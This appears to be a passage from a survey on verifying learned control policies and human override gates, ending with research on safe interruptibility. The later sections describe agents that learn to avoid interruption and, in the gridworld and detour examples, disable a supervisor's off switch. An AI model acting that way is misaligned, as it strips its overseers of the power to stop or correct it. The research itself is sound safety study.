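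The researchers compared RF-ProVe with an exact method and with PREMAP (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). PREMAP uses linear bounds and splitting, and its map includes only inputs that it can prove belong there. The survey uses these results as its benchmark for mapping methods. In the table, coverage is the share of the true region that the map includes, and error is the share of the map that lies outside that region.

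| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Exact method | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 4 | 21 | 100% coverage in 6,352 s | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s, 0.06% error |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 128 | too slow to include | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s, 0.3% error |
| Lunarlander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | 128 | too slow to include | 75.1% in 85 s | 75.6% in 59 s, 0.3% error |
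| Dubinsrejoin (flying in formation) | 8 | 512 | too slow to include | 78.7% in 656 s | 90.1% in 66 s, 0.3% error |

RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times faster than the exact method on VCAS. The coverage target was 90% on VCAS and Dubinsrejoin, and 75% on the other two tasks. PREMAP fell short of the 90% target on Dubinsrejoin.

Whether 90.5% coverage is good enough depends on whether the map shows unsafe or safe inputs. If it shows unsafe inputs, a drone that avoids the mapped region could still enter the missing 9.5%. If it shows safe inputs, the missing part only makes the drone more cautious than necessary, but the 0.06% error becomes dangerous because those inputs are wrongly marked as safe. The survey describes the mapped regions as unsafe, but the VCAS test mapped where the network gives its highest score to the first of nine possible instructions to the pilot.

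These are very small problems. Each VCAS network has about 300 parameters, and the test held one of its four inputs fixed. Even so, the exact method took an hour and three-quarters on average. The Dubinsrejoin network has about 70,000 parameters, and the test covered only part of its input range. A drone that tracks the distance and bearing of five other aircraft needs ten inputs for those measurements, and more for its destination and its own recent turns.

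### Policies with memory

The drone's response to an observation also depends on its memory, so a verifier has to consider every memory the drone could have at that moment.

The memory is a list of numbers, and most possible lists never occur in practice. A verifier that includes them all will report failures that could never happen, but it may miss a real failure if it leaves out a memory the drone could have. Older methods either unroll the network over a fixed number of steps, which soon takes a lot of computation, or convert it into a machine with a limited number of states, which works only for small memories.

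*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, May 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a method that estimates which memories are realistic. During training, it records the agent's memory in each situation and uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a given memory could occur in a given situation. It then generates random memories, keeps the ones that the classifier classifies as possible, and counts how often they lead to an unwanted action.

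The researchers tried this on an agent that moves around a grid and must avoid obstacles. On a 4-by-4 grid, an exact calculation showed that 1.44% of realistic memories led to a violation. Testing random memories without the classifier gave 23.87%, mostly because of memories the agent could never have. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42% in less than a tenth of a second, not counting the time to train the classifier.

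On a 16 by 16 grid, the slower calculation did not finish within the 45-minute limit. RNN-ProVe estimated a violation rate of 0.79%, with a margin of error of 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. That margin may be acceptable for comparing two policies in a grid world, but it would be far too wide for an aircraft. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples.

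RNN-ProVe can verify policies that older tools cannot, but so far only on a small scale. The agents' memories contained 4 to 32 numbers. The method currently requires a finite set of possible situations, observations and actions, so it cannot yet handle the drone, whose positions and turns are continuous. The classifier also learns from memories that arose during training, so the result may not apply to other kinds of memory, such as one left by a pilot's override if training never included overrides.

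### Transformers and teams of agents

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are difficult to verify for a different reason. The splitting method works well for ReLU neurons because the network becomes a straight-line calculation once the verifier has established which neurons are at zero. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to weight each part of its input, remains curved however the verifier splits the problem. Verifiers can still bound it, and the 2026 competition included image-recognition transformers with about 70,000 parameters.

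A transformer acting as an agent also reads a history that grows with every step, so a proof for histories of 100 entries does not automatically cover histories of 101. The survey lists this as an open problem.

The number of possible combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Five drones that can each choose among ten turns have 100,000 joint choices at every step. Marzari and Marchesini avoid this growth by checking each agent separately. They tested this on pairs of agents that have to push a box together, counting a violation when an agent is in front of the box and does not push. On the largest grid, the estimated violation rate was 1.73%.

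That figure is the rate for the worse of the two agents. The chance that at least one of them makes a mistake could be higher. If both had a rate of 1.73%, that chance would be between 1.73% and 3.46%, depending on how often they fail together.

Checking each agent's policy separately is enough when each agent has a clear duty of its own, such as pushing a box, but a verifier has to consider the policies together when a combination of actions could be dangerous. For example, two drones may each make a turn that is safe on its own and still collide because they turned into the same gap.

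### What a proof leaves out

A correct proof can still fail to prevent an accident, because it covers only the requirement that engineers wrote down. Van Wesel and Goodloe contrast rules that are easy to state precisely, such as keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, with rules such as "do not behave erratically", which people understand but nobody has a formula for.

Even a precise requirement can leave out the most dangerous moment. In one problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a collision-avoidance system instructs a pilot to climb or descend as another aircraft approaches. The aircraft lose horizontal separation after 25 seconds, but the requirement covers only the first ten, so proving it would not rule out a collision in the remaining fifteen.

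The same problem shows how much a verification result can depend on the model of the world. With the pilot's aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the system safe on the assumption that the pilot always responds with the middle permitted acceleration. Under the worst permitted acceleration, it found a violation with the same policy.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that their networks were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. They used the failed proof to identify what to fix, then modified the controllers to restore the guarantee.

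The network in the proof can also differ slightly from the one that runs on the drone, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe can fall on either side depending on the software and hardware. Some tools account for rounding, and engineers can require a safety margin large enough to cover the rounding error.

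A proof, like a test, applies only to the version of the policy that engineers checked. Repeating the proof after retraining may be practical when it takes two seconds or even seven minutes, but a policy that keeps learning in flight could change before the verifier finishes.

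## How does adding a human supervisor make the system more complex?

Suppose engineers have proved that the drone's policy never steers it into another aircraft. Their proof assumes that the drone carries out every turn the policy proposes. A remote pilot can replace any of those turns and leave the drone somewhere the policy would never have taken it. The proof is still correct for the policy on its own, but it doesn't cover a drone whose pilot can override the policy.

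### The combined policy

Once a pilot can step in, the drone's behaviour depends on two decision-makers and on a gate, the rule or judgement that decides which of them has control. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write this arrangement as a single combined policy. In slightly simplified notation:

π′(a | s, τ) = g(τ) × h(a | τ) + (1 − g(τ)) × π(a | s)

- π′(a | s, τ) is the probability that the system carries out action a in state s, after the recent history τ.
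- g(τ) is the gate, here the probability that the human has control.
- h(a | τ) is the probability that the human chooses action a.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's own policy chooses it.

Suppose a drone has another aircraft straight ahead. The policy turns left 99% of the time, while the pilot turns right 90% of the time and left the other 10%. If the pilot takes over in 30% of such encounters, the drone turns left in about 72% of them (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.99). An engineer who studied only the policy would expect 99%.

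To verify the combined policy, engineers need to know when the pilot takes over and what the pilot then does. They also need to know which states the overrides lead to, because the policy has to continue from there.

A policy and a human supervisor can each be safe alone but dangerous together. Suppose a drone's policy always passes an oncoming aircraft on the left, and its pilot always passes on the right. If control switches between them at every step, their turns cancel out and the drone flies straight ahead. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) note in *HG-DAgger* that some ways of switching between two stable policies similarly make the whole system unstable.

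The pilot's actions can also depend on the gate. In DAgger, an earlier method for training a policy on human corrections, a weighted random choice at each step determines whether the person's action or the learner's goes to the controls. Drivers may then feel the car responds late, and change how they steer. Kelly and colleagues suspect this is why their DAgger policies became less stable in later rounds of training. They also describe pilots who overcorrect because they know an automatic system is altering their inputs. Engineers therefore cannot measure how the pilot and the agent each fly alone and put the two results into the formula.

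### Counting the overrides

If the pilot takes over once during a stretch of 20 decisions and later hands control back, there are 210 possible overrides. A one-step override can happen at 20 points, a two-step override at 19, and so on down to a single override that lasts all 20 steps (20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210). With exactly two separate overrides, there are 5,985 possibilities. If control can change at every step, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, patterns, including the one with no override.

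These figures count only who has control. If the pilot can choose among ten turns at each step, a single five-step override can follow any of 100,000 different sequences of turns.

A verifier can check all the patterns at once by calculating the positions the drone could reach if, at each step, either the policy or the pilot might be in control. But if the pilot may make any turn at any time, the calculation includes a pilot who steers straight into another aircraft, so no policy can pass the check.

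The engineers therefore have to assume something about the pilot, for example that the pilot never turns towards an aircraft less than 300 metres away. The proof then holds only for pilots who fly that way.

### Proofs that include a person

One way to choose the assumption is to estimate it from data. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a motorised wheelchair that has to reach a door without hitting a robot vacuum cleaner. The user may not fully perceive the vacuum cleaner's movement. Software blends the user's commands with its own, and switching control completely between user and software is a special case of blending.

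To find out how people steer, the researchers had participants carry out tasks in a simulator. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, to estimate how likely a person is to give each command in each state. They calculated the software's commands from this estimate. The blended behaviour had to meet its safety requirement with a stated probability while staying as close as possible to what the person asked for.

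The resulting proof covers the person and the software together, but it depends on the estimate. If a user steers differently from the participants, the blend changes and the proof doesn't apply.

Another approach is to prove safety against everything a modelled person might do, however unlikely. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025), where "HCPS" stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, starts with ACT-R, a psychological simulation of perception, thought and action that runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm puts the simulated driver through many situations and builds a much simpler model with a limited number of states. It chooses the situations itself because recordings of ordinary driving may lack rare actions that matter for safety.

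The researchers then treat driving as a game between the automation and the modelled driver. The automation has a winning strategy if it can avoid every unsafe state, whatever the model allows the driver to do. If it has no such strategy, the designers can refine the model or give the automation more control, such as the power to brake when the driver ignores a warning.

A winning strategy guarantees safety only if the driver behaves as modeled. To check the driver model, the framework tests the strategy against the full ACT-R simulation, which is itself a model of a person. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried their approach on a simplified driving scenario and had not yet used the step that corrects the driver model after a failed check.

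### When people step in

Better models of the human gate need data on real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight people familiar with remotely operated robots and asked each to supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, such as lifting an object. The participants watched two camera views and could take over with a hand controller. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, each a record of one action and its result. The participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

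To judge the robot's actions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task. Each policy's value function gave every state s a value V*(s), which was higher when the robot was closer to success.

The real participants took over after the robot's progress had stalled or gone backwards. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good, relative to the best action available, as they were at other times. Earlier simulated supervisors, by contrast, often stepped in when the robot's current action was poor.

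The researchers turned this finding into a formula for the gate:

g = α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

g = β otherwise

Here sₜ is the current state and sₜ₋ₖ is the state k steps earlier. If the value has risen by less than the threshold δ, the simulated person takes over with probability α, and otherwise with probability β. The fitted values were k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. Because δ is negative, a stall in the fitted model means that the value has fallen by more than 0.158 over nine steps, not just that it has risen slowly. Even when this happens, there is about a 40% chance that the simulated person does not take over.

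The researchers tested the formula on human data they had set aside. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted.

| Model of the human gate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Steps in when the robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Steps in when progress stalls | 17.5% | 60.6% |

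The progress formula is the best of the three, but more than four out of five of its predicted interventions did not happen, and it missed about 40% of the real ones.

The progress formula did much better at ranking training methods. Four participants supervised robots trained with six learning methods, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. Simulated supervisors that followed the formula produced exactly the same ranking. That may be enough for a developer who wants to choose a training method, but not for an engineer who has to know whether a pilot will take over in the next two seconds.

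The participants' corrections were also far from perfect. After a typical human correction, the reference policy would need about 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action. For demonstrations of the whole task, the ratio was 1.9. About 30% of the periods of human control left the robot further from success than before. Even so, every participant's action was better than the robot's in more than half of their corrections.

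Some corrections followed a different plan from the policy's. A person might grasp an object from the left while the policy was learning to grasp it from the right. Both plans can work, but the robot may regain control halfway through one it has not learned to finish. The paper's own learning method, also called Q-OIL, rewards the agent for overridden steps and uses separate critics so that this bonus does not also raise the estimated value of the mistakes before an override.

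The study was small and tested experienced operators on simulated tabletop tasks. A pilot supervising a drone in traffic may behave differently, especially since a drone can make good progress towards its destination while heading for a collision.

If real pilots do respond to progress over time, verification gets harder. When a gate compares the present with the situation nine steps ago, the verifier must track the last nine values as well as the current state, which multiplies the cases just as the drone's own memory does. A gate that depended only on the current state would add no history to track.

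### People judge an agent by its current skill

The same person may also respond differently to the same action as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones. Participants watched the dog do this badly, acceptably or well, then rated its steps on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

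In the last round, every dog took the acceptable but indirect route. On average, people rewarded the route's opening step if it improved on their dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. The average rating for that step was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been acceptable, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The last two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed clearly from the first.

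MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s if the agent behaves as it usually does. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the agent usually earns 2 points from a state, an action worth 5 points has an advantage of +3. Once the agent has learned to earn 8 points from that state, the same action has an advantage of −3.

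An algorithm that treats human ratings as a fixed reward can misinterpret them. Researchers trained a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an earlier algorithm of this kind. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball. Later, when it correctly stayed still, they rewarded it only once, and it drove off. The smaller reward had lowered the algorithm's estimate of how much staying still was worth.

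Their own algorithm, COACH, uses the rating as an estimate of the advantage. They proved that it settles on a policy that no small change would improve, provided people do give feedback this way. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

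These experiments measured ratings rather than overrides. If pilots decide when to take over in a similar way, a pilot might accept a wide detour from a new policy and override the same detour six months later. The override rate could then stay at 5% while the policy improved, because the pilot's standards rose too.

When a policy is still learning, a pilot's supervision creates a second closed loop. The agent changes in response to the pilot, and the pilot's expectations change in response to the agent, so the gate that engineers measured last month may have changed since. Freezing the policy stops the agent from changing, but the pilot continues to learn what to expect from it.

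### Who holds the gate

So far the pilot has decided when to take over. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts this with systems in which the robot requests help. A fixed monitor or a separate learned module can also trigger the handover, and the verifier has to check something different in each case.

When a person controls the gate, the rule for switching control is usually unwritten. In experiments by Kelly and colleagues, a driver supervised a car as it learned to weave between parked cars. The driver took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button. The gate is 1 outside a "permitted set" of states and 0 inside it, and the set contains the states the driver judges safe. A verifier needs a description of that judgement, which can vary between drivers, and evidence that the driver will notice danger in time. Kelly and colleagues consider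 their method unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation.

A person who watches several machines at once has a harder job. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore give the gate to the robot, which asks for help in two cases:

- The state is novel. The researchers train several copies of the policy on different samples of the data, and treat strong disagreement among them as a sign that the state is unfamiliar.
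- The state is risky. A learned Q-function estimates the chance of completing the task from the current state, and a low estimate triggers a request.

The supervisor sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds to each match it. In one test with this budget, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%, which together came to almost twice the budget.

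Ten people supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. When the robots asked for help, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks in a fixed period, compared with 5.1 when the participants had to decide for themselves when to step in. The participants also intervened less often (7.9 times instead of 10.6) and had time to play a card game between requests.

A gate that lets the agent decide when to ask for help is easier to examine than a person's judgement, because engineers can run it on any state. But they have to verify the gate's extra networks as well as the policy, and the agent can ask for help only with dangers it detects. KataGo did not react to the threat to its ring of stones until it was too late, so a gate based on its own evaluations might not have requested help. The timing of requests also affects how much the agent learns from the answers, according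 to *TimelyDAgger* (2026).

Asking for help also takes time, because the person has to respond. In the three-robot study, a robot that asked for help while the participant was busy had to wait its turn, and each robot stood idle for an average of about 26 of a run's 350 steps. A robot arm can usually wait safely, but a drone on a collision course cannot, so the verifier has to consider what the agent does between the request and the answer.

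A fixed monitor adds the least complexity. Its rule is written down, for example "take over if another aircraft comes within 150 metres", and isn't affected by fatigue or changing standards. Engineers have to verify the rule, the sensors it relies on and the controller that takes over. If a pilot can also override the monitor, they still have to account for when the pilot will intervene.

A learned module can decide when to take over and also make the correction. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built one for a robot arm that learns tasks such as folding a towel and inserting a memory module into a computer. It estimates how close the robot is to success and takes over when progress falls short over several steps, much as participants in the Q-OIL study did. It then searches records of past interventions for a similar failure, retrieves a promising state that the robot reached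 afterwards, and steers the robot towards it.

Deng and colleagues compared this module with HiL-SERL, a training system that relies on human corrections. The average success rate after training was 88% with the module and 81% without it. With 20 test runs on each of five tasks, that difference could be due to chance. The difference in human effort was larger. People controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps with the module and 34.3% without it. The module can trigger too early or too late if its estimate of progress is wrong. Deng and colleagues still want a person available for rare or unsafe failures.

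In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train the gate alongside the robot. A scheduler repeatedly chooses between the robot's policy, a controller that steers back towards a demonstrated path, and a program that plans movements from the positions of objects. It must sometimes run the policy without help to measure how much the policy has improved. A person can still override all three.

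Across five tasks, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives. The scheduler had taken over almost all of the supervisor's work, leaving people in control of only 0.77% of training steps. People and automated helpers together controlled 56.04% of steps, so the robot followed its own policy for less than half of training. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as its success rate rose from zero to 88.33%.

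A learned module saves the most human effort but also gives the verifier the most to check. UniIntervene's combined policy includes a large vision-language model, a store of past failures and a second policy for recovery. In UniIntervene++, the gate also changes as it learns. Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task, so a proof about the gate could be out of date within the hour. Freezing the scheduler after training would solve that problem, but the verifier would still have to cover each controller and the switches between them.

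### Why most alarms can be false

Agent requests, monitors and learned modules all depend on some kind of alarm, and an alarm that sounds accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is hazardous. An alarm catches 95% of the hazards and goes off on 1% of safe decisions. Over a million decisions, the expected numbers are:

| | Hazardous decisions | Safe decisions |
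|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (about 0.94%) are real. If the drone makes one decision per second, the pilot hears an alarm about every 99 seconds and a real one about every three hours.

Detecting all 100 hazards would still leave more than 99% of alarms false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

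Another option is to wait for two alarms in a row. If errors at successive steps were independent, about 90 real hazards and 100 false alarms would pass this test, so almost half the alarms would be real. But a dirty sensor can produce a false alarm at every step until someone cleans it, and waiting for confirmation uses up time the pilot may need.

False alarms matter for safety because each one may lead to an unnecessary override. Suppose the pilot responds to every alarm and resolves all 95 real hazards, but also makes about 10,000 unnecessary overrides, one in 100 of which creates a new hazard. The pilot would then cause about 100 hazards, more than the 95 resolved. A pilot who ignores most alarms avoids this problem but also misses real dangers. To calculate the overall risk, engineers need to know how often the alarm goes off and how the pilot responds to it.

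### When a gate makes the system simpler

A supervisor can make a system more reliable while making it harder to verify. People often know things that the agent doesn't. Kelly and colleagues build this into their formula by giving the human the full state and the agent only an observation. In ring-threading tests by Hoque and colleagues, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts by itself and in all 20 with human help. With only 20 assisted attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

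Some gates also reduce complexity by keeping the system within a small set of states. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) points out that many tasks require only a small part of what an agent could explore, and adds emergency stops that end an attempt when the agent leaves that part. In the paper's experiments, agents could learn about ten times faster or more. The stops can slightly reduce performance, since the best solution may lie partly outside the permitted states.

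Kelly and colleagues found that a driver's unwritten rule for when to take over can help define a permitted set of states. They recorded how strongly several copies of the car's policy disagreed each time the driver took over, and used the average from the later takeovers as a threshold. States with less disagreement formed the estimated permitted set. When simulated drives began inside this set, the car crashed about once every 1,650 metres, compared with once every 133 metres when they began outside it. It also left the road about one-twentieth as often. Even the lower crash rate is far from safe, and the test did not force the car to stay inside the set.

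If a gate keeps the system inside a known set, verification can become much easier. Suppose a monitor takes over whenever a third aircraft is about to come within range, and flies a fixed holding pattern until that aircraft has gone. The policy then has to deal with at most two aircraft. With 120 possible positions for each, there are 14,400 arrangements (120²), compared with about 25 billion for five aircraft.

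Engineers would still have to prove that the monitor always acts before the third aircraft arrives, that the holding pattern is safe in the surrounding traffic, and that the drone is back in a permitted state when the policy regains control. These proofs would probably be easier than a proof about a neural network in heavy traffic, because the monitor's rule and the holding pattern are both fixed. A pilot with the same written instructions would simplify the problem in the same way only if they followed them every time.

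## What does an agent learn from being overridden?

A frozen policy learns nothing lasting from an override, but many robots train under human supervision, and a manufacturer may retrain its drone on data collected in service. In both cases, overrides become training data. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that people often take over when a robot errs and that these interventions supply corrective examples. If a pilot keeps taking control in one corridor, the policy may learn to fly better there. It may also learn to avoid the corridor, or to fly in whatever way makes the pilot less likely to step in.

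### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot with two jobs. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because its designers care more about the boxes outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it indoors to keep it dry, so those trips earn nothing. An average trip therefore earns 0.5, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside.

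An agent is safely interruptible if it learns neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats this as one part of corrigibility, the wider aim of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

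- I(s), the initiation function, gives the states that call for an interruption. It might be 1 at the edge of a cliff or after an operator has pressed a red button, and 0 elsewhere.
- πᴵᴺᵀ, the interruption policy, determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping or backing away from the cliff.
- θₜ, a number from 0 to 1, limits the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t.

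The agent then behaves according to:

INT(π)(a | s) = θₜ I(s) × πᴵᴺᵀ(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) × π(a | s)

This has the same form as the combined policy of a pilot and a drone, with θₜ I(s) as the gate. θₜ is the chance that the button works once somebody has pressed it, not the chance that somebody presses it.

The button has to fail sometimes during learning because the agent must try its own actions to find out what they are worth. If interruptions always took effect in a certain state, the agent would never act for itself there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore hold θₜ below 1 and let it rise towards 1 as training goes on. One schedule that they prove sufficient is

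θₜ = 1 − c / ln t

where c is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. With c = 1, the button fails 14.5% of the time after a thousand steps and still fails 7.2% of the time after a million. With c = 0.1, the failure rate after a million steps is 0.7%. Even that would be too high for an emergency stop on a real drone. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), who use similar schedules in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. With a less active operator, θₜ could rise faster.

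Orseau and Armstrong's main proof shows that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, is safely interruptible. This means that however often people interrupt the agent as it learns, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, lacks this property but gains it with a small change.

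The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A real drone violates the assumption about reachable states when it crashes, because it can't return to its earlier states. A simulator can satisfy that assumption by starting a new flight after each crash.

Orseau and Armstrong also address the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because shutdown lowers its expected reward. As a counterexample, they describe an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They prove that this agent can be safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. No real computer could run it, so the result shows only that great capability and safe interruptibility are compatible in principle.

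### Proposed actions, executed actions and four ways to learn

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the ordinary model:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, the executed action is always the proposed one, so the probability equals π(a | s). The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who examines the neural network before letting the agent continue. It can also describe damaged motors, or errors caused by compressing a network to fit a small computer.

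In the ordinary model, several standard learning methods lead to the same best policy. When the executed action can differ from the proposed one, they can lead to different policies. Three of the four methods below keep an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After the agent executes a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target. The targets differ only in the choice of next action, a′.

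| Method | What it learns towards | Do overrides change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best action in s′ | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ comes from the agent's policy π | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed in s′ | Yes, for overrides on later steps |
| Direct reward maximisation | the policy with the highest average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | Yes, for all overrides |

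Overrides don't change the values Q-learning converges to, because each update concerns the executed action. When a pilot makes the drone turn left, the algorithm updates its value for turning left, and a left turn has the same consequences whoever chose it. Overrides only affect how often the algorithm updates each value.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values the task would have without overrides, if the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and they construct a case where no solution exists.

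A small example shows the difference in behaviour. An agent can take a direct path to a goal that gives a reward of 10, but half the time a supervisor halts it on that path and it gets no reward. It can also make a detour to press a button that disables the supervisor's switch, which reduces its reward by 2. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

A reward maximiser compares the average results:

Direct path: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

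Detour: 10 − 2 = 8

It takes the detour and disables the switch.

Once on the direct path, a Q-learning agent can "go on", which leads to the goal and is worth 10, or "halt", which is worth 0. The target uses the higher value, so the direct path is worth 10, as if no override existed. The agent therefore prefers it to the detour and leaves the switch alone. Virtual Sarsa gives the same result because the policy always proposes "go on". Empirical Sarsa averages over the executed actions, so the agent values the direct path at 5 and takes the detour.

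Because it leaves the switch alone, the Q-learning agent earns an average reward of 5 when it could have earned 8, however long it trains.

The reward maximiser's choice depends on how often the supervisor steps in. If the supervisor halts the agent with probability p, the detour yields more expected reward only when 10(1 − p) is less than 8, so p must exceed 0.2. An agent that is halted one time in ten will leave the switch alone, and its developers might wrongly conclude that it is safely interruptible. The same training method would produce an agent that disables the switch if the supervisor halted it more than one time in five.

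Q-learning's result also depends on correct records. If the software logs "go on" for steps where the supervisor halted the agent, the value of "go on" becomes an average of 10 and 0. The direct path then appears to be worth 5, so Q-learning takes the detour too.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns this kind of problem into small puzzles on a grid. In the off-switch puzzle, an agent must walk through a narrow warehouse corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point at every step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent, which represents a supervisor preventing a collision with warehouse workers. A stopped agent stays there, losing points, until the attempt ends. The agent can avoid being stopped by first walking to a button, which takes a few extra steps.

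The whisky puzzle concerns damage the agent does to itself. A flask of whisky lies on the way to a goal worth 50 points. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent's moves are random 90% of the time and it struggles to reach the goal, so a sensible agent walks around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four ways of learning on simplified versions of both puzzles. They represented direct reward maximisation with an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward.

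| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No method got both puzzles right. The ones that left the switch alone also ignored real damage to their own control, and the ones that avoided the damage disabled the switch. To the learning algorithm, the supervisor and the whisky are the same thing, a reason why the executed action differs from the proposed one. An algorithm either takes such differences into account or it doesn't. (Some virtual Sarsa runs wavered between strategies in the off-switch puzzle, which Langlois and Everitt put down to a fixed learning rate.)

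Designers can get the right behaviour in both puzzles if they decide in advance how to record each kind of difference between proposed and executed actions. For the whisky, the software would log the action the agent proposed, so that the stumbling becomes part of the environment and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid it. For the supervisor, it would log the executed action. A drone's software could likewise log the proposed turn when a damaged control surface weakens it, and the executed turn when the pilot overrides it. This works only if the software can detect which of the two has happened, and if the change to the action depends only on the current state and what the policy would do there.

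Ignoring overrides can also help expose a faulty reward. In one experiment, a supervisor tested each policy in simulation before the real task. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the faulty reward in the real task, while Q-learning misbehaved in both, which exposed the fault.

### Does the on-policy distinction explain the results?

Reinforcement learning algorithms are either on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, whereas an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy while the agent follows another.

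Orseau and Armstrong use the distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning to explain why Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, and Leike and colleagues explain the two puzzles in the same way. An off-policy algorithm does not need its own policy to be in control to learn, so a supervisor taking over makes no difference to what it learns.

Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy because it draws the next action from the agent's current policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning. They argue that an agent's behaviour depends on the equation its algorithm solves in the long run.

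The disagreement is partly about what "following" a policy means. During an override, the agent does not execute the actions its policy proposes. If the policy being followed is whatever produces the executed actions, virtual Sarsa counts as off-policy and the older explanation still holds.

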